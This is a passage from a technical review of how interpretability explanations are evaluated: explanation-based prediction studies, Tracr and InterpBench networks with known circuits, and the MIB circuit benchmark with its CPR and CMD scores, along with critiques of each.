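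In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest reason, while Sonnet cited her low salary and entry-level job for her age and degree. In the changed record, she had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they had that model's explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

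Such clear cases are unusual. The table shows NSG averaged over the three best models of each family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than one borrowed from a different model, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. But the borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own, so most of the benefit came from information that a different model could supply once it knew the answer.

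Part of that benefit may arise because explanations argue for the model's original answer, which could make predictors more inclined to repeat it regardless of the reasons given. When the model kept its answer, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. Comparing the model's own explanations with borrowed ones largely controls for this effect, since both argue for the same answer.

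Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small, and it is unclear which predictors they excluded from the test. According to the main text, they excluded predictors related to either model, but according to the formula in the appendix, they excluded only those related to the model that wrote the explanation. If they followed the formula, the two columns come from partly different sets of predictors, which could affect differences this small.

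### Whether predictors use the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, question whether language models used as predictors make much use of explanations. They explained text classifiers for six datasets, including film reviews, news topics and short biographies labelled by profession. The predictor received 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some conditions, explanations of those outputs. It then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The researchers chose half of the classifier's outputs to be wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

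Each condition with explanations had a baseline that used the same prompt without the explanations. For three of the four predictors, lists of important concepts usually added one to three points. Highlighted words significantly helped only one predictor, and written rationales significantly helped none. The fourth predictor, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations.

Poché and colleagues suggest that predictors mostly solve the classification task themselves. On several datasets, a predictor that saw only the task description and class names already scored above 0.7. On IMDB film reviews, the predictors nearly always gave the correct label, so they matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

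Hiding the class names should prevent this shortcut, but it creates another form of leakage. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". When the class names were hidden, this explanation beat every real concept method and scored 0.138 higher than no explanation. It lets the predictor identify which label is which, but contains nothing about how the classifier works.

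Some of this objection does not apply to Mayne and colleagues' result. A predictor that ignored the explanations would have a gain of about zero, but they found a positive gain for all 18 models, and the gain changed when they replaced the explanations. Knowledge of the task cannot produce the gain by itself, because the predictor has the same knowledge in both conditions. If anything, it raises the baseline and leaves less to gain. Hidden class names could not leak either, because the predictors always saw the real answer options.

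The experiments also differ in ways that favour a larger gain for Mayne and colleagues. They tested each explanation on a close neighbour of the explained input, while Poché and colleagues tested on new texts. Mayne and colleagues' tasks were also harder to solve from general knowledge. On the six datasets with correct answers, the explained models averaged only 39% to 67% accuracy. The rationales in Poché and colleagues' study came from a separate language model, so their failure is weak evidence about models that explain themselves.

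The objection does affect how to interpret the size of the gain. For most models, the predictors were right about 80% of the time with explanations and about 70% without them. The gain also depends on the predictor. NSG, calculated from the published accuracies, is about 24% for the two strongest predictors and 33% to 36% for the other three, with the same kinds of explanation. Normalising therefore does not remove the effect of the predictor, and a score of 35% does not correspond to a fixed amount of faithfulness. A low score may also mean that the predictor failed to use information in the explanation.

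Poché and colleagues say their results do not establish that predictors make no use of explanations. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. The two studies are compatible if predictors can use explanations but often have an easier way to find the answer.

### Highlighted words and written reasoning on one scale

Most benchmarks can score only one kind of explanation. Token F1, for example, needs highlighted words and cannot score a paragraph. A predictor can use any explanation expressed in words, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses prediction to compare explanations of different granularities.

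One study used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which each passage has several questions and some have no answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions in each pair. The study then identified the most important sentence in the passage, and the most important word in that sentence, by altering parts of the passage and observing the effect on the answer. A fixed template turned these into text, such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'" for a question about who patented an engine. The models also wrote their own explanations, either after the answer or as reasoning before it. GPT-5 mini predicted the models' answers from the explanations.

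The table shows the change in the percentage of follow-up answers that the predictor got exactly right:

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Explanation after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Sentence and word, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
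| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The explanations made up of single words were nearly useless, and the reworded version did much worse than the plain templates, although it reads more naturally. Length explains only part of this, because the reworded explanations averaged about 31 words, nearly as many as the reasoning, while those made up of single words averaged 10.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Hong and Roth's formula includes the passage among the predictor's inputs, but their published prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. An explanation can therefore help by supplying facts from the passage. In one published example, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning includes the fact that the passage covers only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor correctly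 changes its guess from 1890 to "no answer". Even without the explanation, anyone who had read the passage would know that the question has no answer.

Hong and Roth's controls suggest that such facts account for much of the gain. Reasoning from one of the other two models produced 79% to 98% of the gain from a model's own reasoning, similar to the pattern in Mayne and colleagues' study. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points, while the sentence identified as most important added 16.9. The attribution method therefore contributed something, but an important sentence may also contain more useful facts.

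The ranking is more stable than the sizes of the gains. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor for Llama, reasoning still gave the largest gain, 17.9 points, but the gain from the most important sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each larger model, with or without the larger model's explanations as extra training data. Sentence and word explanations made almost no difference in this test, while Llama's reasoning still added 15.3 points.

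Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations for the user were more predictive than their reasoning, so the advantage of reasoning over explanation is not general. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, whereas the reasoning in Hong and Roth's study averaged only 31 to 36 words. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study also had the full description of each case, so they had less need for extra facts.

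### Why a good prediction does not establish the cause

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. They acknowledge, however, that better predictions alone do not confirm that an explanation contains the model's real criteria.

Suppose a model predicts that every employee with a low salary will leave, but always gives the entry-level job as its reason. If all entry-level employees have low salaries and all other employees have high salaries, someone who believes the explanation will predict the model's answers correctly every time, even though the job doesn't affect those answers. Testing the model on a low-paid executive would show that the explanation is wrong, because the model would still predict that the executive will leave.

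Real records may never contain a low-paid executive, which Mayne and colleagues give as an example of the unrealistic inputs their method avoids. Using real records keeps the inputs natural, but it removes some cases that could distinguish the true reason for a model's answer from a factor that merely accompanies that reason.

Real data on borrowed explanations also show that an explanation can help predict a model's answers without reporting how the model reached them. A Gemini model has no access to the computation behind GPT-5.2's answer, but its explanation of that answer can still help predict GPT-5.2's later answers. The extra benefit of a model's own explanation need not come from such a report either. A model that generally treats short employment as a risk may mention it in its explanation and also rely on it in later answers, whether or not short employment decided this particular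 case.

An explanation can also name a true cause and get no credit. "Arthur" may well have been the most important word for the answer about the engine, but knowing this doesn't help predict the model's answer to the next question about the passage. A low score in Hong and Roth's test is therefore weak evidence that word attributions are unfaithful.

To establish what caused a model's answer, researchers must either intervene on the stated reason or use a model whose reason is known in advance. AuditBench and Pando take the second approach and combine it with prediction, giving the predictor interpretability tools and a model with an implanted behaviour. A more direct option is to build a network whose whole mechanism is known and check whether a method finds it.

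## Networks with known circuits in Tracr and InterpBench

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small leaves out part of what the model does, so a method that returns a different set of heads isn't necessarily wrong. Networks built to run a chosen algorithm avoid this problem because their circuits are known. Tracr writes the weights of such networks directly, while InterpBench trains them. In both cases, the explanation is a circuit of attention heads, MLPs and their connections, which is checked against the known circuit.

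### How Tracr turns a program into weights

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), by Weiss and others, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Its variables are sequences with one value per token. An *elementwise* operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. For each position, a *select-aggregate* operation averages the values at a selected set of positions, as an attention head does.

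Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example, frac_prevs, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token. It then averages is_x over the current position and all earlier ones. For the input "x a c x", the values are:

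| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It translates the first operation into an MLP and the second into an attention head that attends equally to the current and earlier positions. It then assigns these parts to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and constructs the weight matrices.

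The finished network has 14 numbers in its residual stream, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs. Attention comes before the MLP in every layer, but this program needs the MLP first, so the network has two layers. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing, so a correct method should return only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head.

### Why compiled networks are poor stand-ins

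RASP programs are hard to write, which limited the number of such networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 programs with their compiled networks in *TracrBench*. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. They checked each program and its network against an ordinary Python version on 1,000 inputs.

Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. Compiled networks also have no *superposition*, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. These differences can make a test far too easy. A method that returned every component with a non-zero output would find the frac_prevs circuit perfectly, but would return nearly all of a trained model.

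Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a compressed residual stream. The frac_prevs network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also got almost every answer right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction. It seemed to encode each token's target position as a number on a scale, while the compiled network used a separate dimension for each position. The program therefore no longer described exactly what the network did.

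### Interchange intervention training and the strict version

InterpBench trains a network to match an algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its answers. It uses *interchange intervention training* (IIT), a method by Geiger and others. The researcher first assigns each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. The training then applies an interchange intervention (activation patching), which replaces the values of a step and its assigned component with the values they take on another input, called the source. The training penalises any difference between the algorithm's resulting output and the network's.

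For frac_prevs, suppose the base input is "x a c x" and the source input is "a a x x". If is_x is taken from the source, the algorithm outputs 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. The network must output the same values on the base input when its first MLP's output is replaced with that MLP's output on the source.

Plain IIT never intervenes on components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the nodes compute the following values, and the output is their sum (the values are invented):

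- A = 3x + 2 (in the circuit)
- B = x (outside it)
- C = −x (outside it)

For a base input of 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. With A taken from a source input of 4, it outputs 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm does, so plain IIT has no error to correct. But with B taken from the source instead, the network outputs 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. B affects the output even though it is labeled as outside the circuit, so a method that correctly reported B would get a lower score.

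*Strict IIT* (SIIT) also intervenes on components outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base input. Both versions include an ordinary penalty for wrong answers without any intervention. Two measures show whether the training worked:

- *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interventions on circuit components after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.
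- *Strict interchange intervention accuracy* (SIIA) is the share of interventions on components outside the circuit that leave the network's output unchanged.

The network with A, B and C has an IIA of 100% but fails on SIIA whenever the source differs from the base.

A component outside the circuit can contribute a constant to the output even when SIIA is perfect. If A were 3x + 1, B always 1 and C always 0, both measures would be 100%. For an input of 1, setting B to zero would still change the output from 5 to 4.

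### How well the circuits hold

Of the 86 networks in InterpBench, 85 implement RASP programs, 59 of which come from TracrBench. The remaining network performs the IOI task with a simplified circuit of three heads, each assigned to a whole layer. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads can be outside the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the RASP networks, all trained to 100% on both measures. Replacing the output of a single component outside the circuit with its value on another input almost never changed the answer, and did so at most 9% of the time. In networks trained with plain IIT, several outside components had large effects. But in one strict network, setting a typical outside component to zero changed 75% of the outputs. Constant contributions like B's could explain this.

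The circuits also did not always work well alone. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average outputs at once, accuracy was between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks, but 53% and 0% on the two tasks with numerical answers. The 0% was on the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, where an error of 0.05 or more counted as wrong. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, only 84% of the answers were right. Gupta and colleagues suggest that averaging so many components at once puts the network in an unfamiliar state. If so, a discovery method that scores circuits by how well they work alone could reject the correct one.

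For the 69 networks added later, the training intervened on a random half of the components outside the circuit at the same time. This makes it harder for components to compensate for each other, as the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small do. The newer networks seem better in this respect. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them by replacing the values of everything outside the circuit with values from other inputs. The known circuits still gave the full network's answer 97% to 100% of the time.

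### Evidence of realism

To test how realistic the networks were, Gupta and colleagues trained "natural" networks on the same tasks without interventions. For the frac_prevs task, they compared each network's weight distribution with the natural network's using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the strict one.

They also ran a circuit discovery method, ACDC, on each type of network at various thresholds and measured accuracy after removing the components it excluded from the circuit. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the natural networks' accuracy was 0.80 for strict networks and 0.57 for Tracr networks. Networks trained with plain IIT were slightly closer to the natural networks on both tests (0.12 and 0.86), though Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a conclusion.

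The strict networks are clearly more realistic than compiled ones, but the evidence that they resemble natural networks is limited. Similar weight distributions are weak evidence of similar computation, because shuffling a network's weights would destroy its computation without changing the distribution. The natural networks are also small and trained on a single algorithmic task, so a network can resemble them without resembling a language model.

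### Five discovery methods compared

When the circuit is known, researchers can measure a method's *precision*, the share of the connections it returns that belong to the circuit, and its *recall*, the share of the circuit's connections that it returns. If a circuit has 5 connections and a method returns 8, 4 of them correct, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.8. Mueller and colleagues trained their own InterpBench-style network for the IOI task so that MIB could include these measures.

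Gupta and colleagues instead used AUROC, which here is the probability that a random connection in the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can hide poor precision when circuits are small. The method in the example wrongly returns only 4 of the 95 connections outside the circuit, which looks good on an ROC curve, but those 4 make up half of the connections it returns.

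They compared five methods:

- *ACDC* (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output, intervening on one connection at a time and dropping those with little effect.
- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these interventions at once.
- *EAP-IG* improves the estimate by combining gradients from several points.
- *Node-level subnetwork probing* (node SP) learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many.
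- *Edge-level subnetwork probing* (edge SP) does the same for connections.

The table compares ACDC with the other four methods on the 16 networks. The effect size is roughly the chance that ACDC has the higher AUROC when each method's score comes from a randomly chosen network, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
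| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and node SP. An earlier comparison by Conmy and others, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and SP. But Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of SP is too strong. ACDC's lead over edge SP was tiny, and the p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for the ten pairs of methods they tested. The scoring may also have put node SP at a disadvantage, because it counted a connection as selected whenever node SP kept the components at both ends, even if the known circuit doesn't use that connection.

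The test-bed may partly explain EAP's poor result. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the strict networks, possibly because they had trained these networks to 100% on both measures. EAP might do better on models with normal gradients if small gradients caused its failure. This possibility weakens a common argument for artificial networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, and Gupta and colleagues say that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the largest language models.

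Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used the known circuits to train a method for finding circuits. They made new networks from 30 TracrBench programs and kept the 8 that passed their checks. Their method is a neural network that takes another network's graph of connections as input. It was trained on 25 cases and had a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 others. A version that scored each connection without information from its neighbours still reached 0.926.

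High scores like these could partly reflect how the networks were made. According to Gupta and colleagues, strict training makes the outputs of components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A learned method could therefore do well by selecting components whose outputs vary, a shortcut that wouldn't work on ordinary models. Comparing the method with a simple ranking of components by how much their outputs vary would show how much this shortcut could contribute to the scores. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

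### From these networks to large models

Most InterpBench circuits are tiny. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the role of every component in 84 of the circuits. These have 1.94 components on average. Of the 163 components in total, 120 are MLPs and the other 43 are attention heads, so at least 41 circuits have no attention heads. Many programs change each number separately, for example by cubing it, so their networks don't test whether a method can follow information between positions.

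Each network also performs only one task, so a method never has to separate circuits that share components. The networks have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders. SynthSAEBench instead uses synthetic data with many known features. The guarantee that components outside the circuit have no effect covers only inputs like those in training. On other inputs, such a component could become active.

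Ordinary models have a less clear boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network. In InterpBench's IOI network, replacing a component's output changed the answer at least 48% of the time if the component was in the circuit, and at most 0.1% of the time if it wasn't. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' circuit. There, the answer changed an average of 2.8% of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some outside components had more effect than some inside. These figures leave out the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues didn't study. Replacing its output changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

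Geng and colleagues tested more directly whether results carry over to ordinary pretrained models. They ran four discovery methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms. The table shows how often circuits of the same size gave the full model's answer when all values outside them were replaced with values from other inputs. For the year task, it instead shows how often they gave a valid year.

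| | Known or published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench, average of ten | 99.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| IOI | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Later year | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

The InterpBench ranking only partly holds on the ordinary tasks. EAP-IG also did well on most of them, but edge SP, which ranked second on InterpBench, came last on IOI and acronyms. Geng and colleagues limited edge SP to 300 training updates, which may have been too few for the larger models. EAP's low average on InterpBench comes mostly from two networks, where it scored 59% and 26%.

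On all ten InterpBench networks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the full network's answers at least as well, on average, as the known circuit did. But EAP-IG returned at least 25 different circuits for each network, and at most one can be identical to the known circuit. Matching the full network's answers is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right connections. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) makes the same point about circuits in general. The known circuits are also imprecise about connections. InterpBench specifies components, and Geng and colleagues included every outgoing connection of each one, so some of those connections may do nothing.

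Results for explaining circuits may carry over even less well. Khan and colleagues gave language-model agents a circuit and asked them to work out, by experiment, what each component does. On InterpBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions, scoring 0.59 out of 1, against 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.46 for GPT-5.4. On a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama 3, Gemini described only one component correctly, while Claude got eight right and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes. The Llama circuit included components that looked important but had little causal effect. Strict training is designed to exclude such components from InterpBench circuits. One circuit is too few to rank the agents, but it shows a kind of error that InterpBench is unlikely to reveal.

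Geng and colleagues also tested the kind of faithfulness score that is used when the true circuit is unknown. The score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. The researchers compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. The circuit with the better score matched fewer of the full model's answers on new inputs in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the ordinary models. For EAP-IG, the figure rose from 2.5%, the lowest of the four methods, to 24.4%, the highest.

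Some of these reversals are expected, because probabilities and final answers are different measures and each was calculated from only 100 prompts. The average loss was also small, at most about two percentage points for any method. But reversals became more common when the test zeroed everything outside the circuit, reaching 28.9% on InterpBench and 41.2% on the ordinary models.

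## Circuits of ordinary models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers have to judge a proposed circuit by how well it works. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to standardise this test. In its circuit track, an explanation is a set of components and connections in a naturally trained model, and the evaluation type is intervention. The test leaves the circuit intact, replaces everything outside it with values from a counterfactual input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. (MIB's other track covers causal variables.)

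### Four tasks and four models

| Task | Example | Counterfactual | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Bob gives the apple | GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | "The sum of 42 and 29 is:" | Llama 3.1 |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | Options in another order or with other letters | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 |
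| ARC (school science) | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options | As for MCQA | Gemma 2 (easy questions), Llama 3.1 (easy and hard) |

The models have between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. IOI and arithmetic were already popular in circuit research. Mueller and colleagues added the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had hardly studied them, and methods can end up tuned to a few familiar tasks. A circuit is only worth looking for if the model can do the task, so GPT-2 small appears only in IOI, since it gets at most 10% of the answers right on the other tasks.

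Every input has fixed counterfactuals, because changing the counterfactual changes what a circuit has to do. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name.

Anyone can develop a method on the public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. Users upload either nine circuits of different sizes or an importance score for every component or connection. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects that don't occur in the public ones. The private MCQA set has only 50 questions, so small differences in score on it mean little.

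### Faithfulness and its two summaries

Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer. In the arithmetic example, this is the logit of 91 minus the logit of 71, the answer to the counterfactual. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* is:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose *m* is 6 for the full model, −4 for ∅ and 3.5 for the circuit. Then *f* = (3.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference between ∅ and the full model.

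A circuit can also score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has some of these components in the IOI task, and Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads. A circuit meant to show what helps the model succeed can leave them out, but a full account of the model's behaviour has to include them.

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. Both cover circuits of many sizes, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. If *C*ₖ is a circuit with a share *k* of the model's connections, then:

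- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*
- integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. MIB measures *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). CPR and CMD usually come from different circuits. Mueller and colleagues pick the connections with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

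Two invented methods, each measured at only three sizes, show how the scores can disagree:

| | *f* with no connections | *f* with half | *f* with all | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For method A, CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1.6)/2 + 0.5 × (1.6 + 1)/2 = 1.05. The method's values differ from 1 by 1, 0.6 and 0, so CMD is 0.5 × (1 + 0.6)/2 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.55. Method A wins on CPR and loses on CMD because its half-size circuit outperforms the model.

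Random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. A curve that stays at 0 until the circuit has half the connections and then rises to 1 has the same values, so a random half of a model recovers almost nothing.

The formulas give large circuits most of the weight. With MIB's ten sizes, the circuit with half the connections accounts for 40% of the total, while all the circuits with 5% or less account for about 7%. A method could get a CMD below 0.02 even if its circuits with up to 1% of the connections recovered nothing. This is a drawback because a person could hope to understand only the small circuits.

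### One scale for nodes, connections and neurons

Some methods select whole components (nodes), others select connections (edges), and others select neurons, which in MIB means single numbers in a component's output vector. To compare their sizes, MIB uses a *weighted edge count*:

|*C*| = Σ (selected neurons of *u* / all neurons of *u*), summed over the connections (*u*, *v*) in the circuit

Suppose an attention head has 40 outgoing connections and an output vector of 64 numbers. Selecting one of its connections adds 1 to the count, and selecting the whole head adds 40. Selecting 16 of its 64 numbers adds 40 × 16/64 = 10. Dividing the count by the number of connections in the model gives *k*.

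This makes whole components expensive. A method that selects nodes has to pay for every outgoing connection, including those the task doesn't need.

### How the methods find a circuit

- *Exact edge patching* replaces the value passed along one connection with its counterfactual value and measures the change in *m*. It needs a separate run for every connection, so Mueller and colleagues could use it only on GPT-2 small and Qwen. They left out any method that took more than a week.
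- *Attribution patching* estimates these effects by multiplying the change in a component's output by the slope of *m* at the receiving end. The version for connections is EAP, and the one for nodes is NAP.
- *Attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG and NAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the original and the counterfactual. EAP-IG-inputs moves the input vectors from one to the other and lets the model compute the rest. EAP-IG-activations moves the internal values of each layer separately, which takes longer.
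- *Learned masks* give each connection an adjustable probability of being in the circuit. Training keeps the output close to the full model's while penalising the number of connections kept. MIB uses a version called uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which needs too much memory for the larger models.
- *Information flow routes* (IFR) doesn't intervene at all. It selects a connection if the sending component's output closely resembles the receiving component's input, on the assumption that the first has written the second.

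For EAP, the estimated effect of the connection from *u* to *v* is:

effect ≈ (*a*ᵤ − *a*′ᵤ) × ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵥ

where *a*ᵤ and *a*′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the original and the counterfactual input, and *a*ᵥ is the input of *v*. The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes along the way. Suppose *u*'s output is a single number that falls from 4 to 0, and *m* is nearly flat around 4 but steep below 2. With a slope of 0.1 at the starting point, EAP estimates an effect of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the average slope over the whole range is 0.8, the true effect is 3.2, and EAP-IG would come much closer to it.

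### Which methods do best

The table shows CMD, then CPR, for the three combinations of model and task on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method. The last column shows AUROC (higher is better) on their InterpBench-style IOI network, whose circuit is known.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | 0.28 |
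| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | 0.74 |
| NAP-IG | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.62 |
| NAP | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.30 |
| IFR | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.71 |
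| Random | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method overall. Its average CPR across all 11 combinations of model and task is 1.56, compared with 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for EAP. Its lead on CMD is much smaller, with an average of 0.07, compared with 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG-activations.

UGS does better on CMD than on CPR, as expected from a method trained to imitate the full model. The node methods have poor CMD scores, probably because they have to include whole nodes, but they have the highest CPR on a few combinations of a model and a multiple-choice task. Every method has trouble with the hard ARC questions. None gets a CMD below 0.18 on them, while several get 0.01 or less on arithmetic with the same model.

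### Good scores and wrong connections

Exact edge patching measures what the other methods estimate, but it doesn't always score best. It has the best CMD and CPR for GPT-2 small on IOI. But on the network with the known circuit, its AUROC is 0.28, well below the 0.44 of random scores. It also does badly on IOI in Qwen, where the two EAP-IG methods have almost perfect CMD scores.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. First, exact patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. Second, it tests each connection separately, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Two connections that can stand in for each other may both look unimportant, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that when connections enter the same component, the effect of one can depend on the other.

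Using fewer examples doesn't explain the low AUROC very well, because random noise should pull it towards 0.5, not far below. The second explanation is more plausible, because ACDC also uses exact interventions but leaves out the connections it has already rejected when it tests the next one, and it did well on InterpBench. However, EAP also scores each connection separately and still reaches 0.73 on the known circuit, while UGS considers many connections at once and isn't the best method. With only one network, it is hard to tell how much of the result is specific to that network.

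Other methods also rank differently on the two tests. IFR matches EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit, but its CMD for GPT-2 small is 14 times as high. EAP can also find circuits using average values instead of counterfactual ones. This raises its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 but worsens its CMD for GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to give better CMD scores because the test itself uses them. A method's CMD score therefore depends partly on whether it makes the same kind of change as the test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for finding and testing circuits, warns that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

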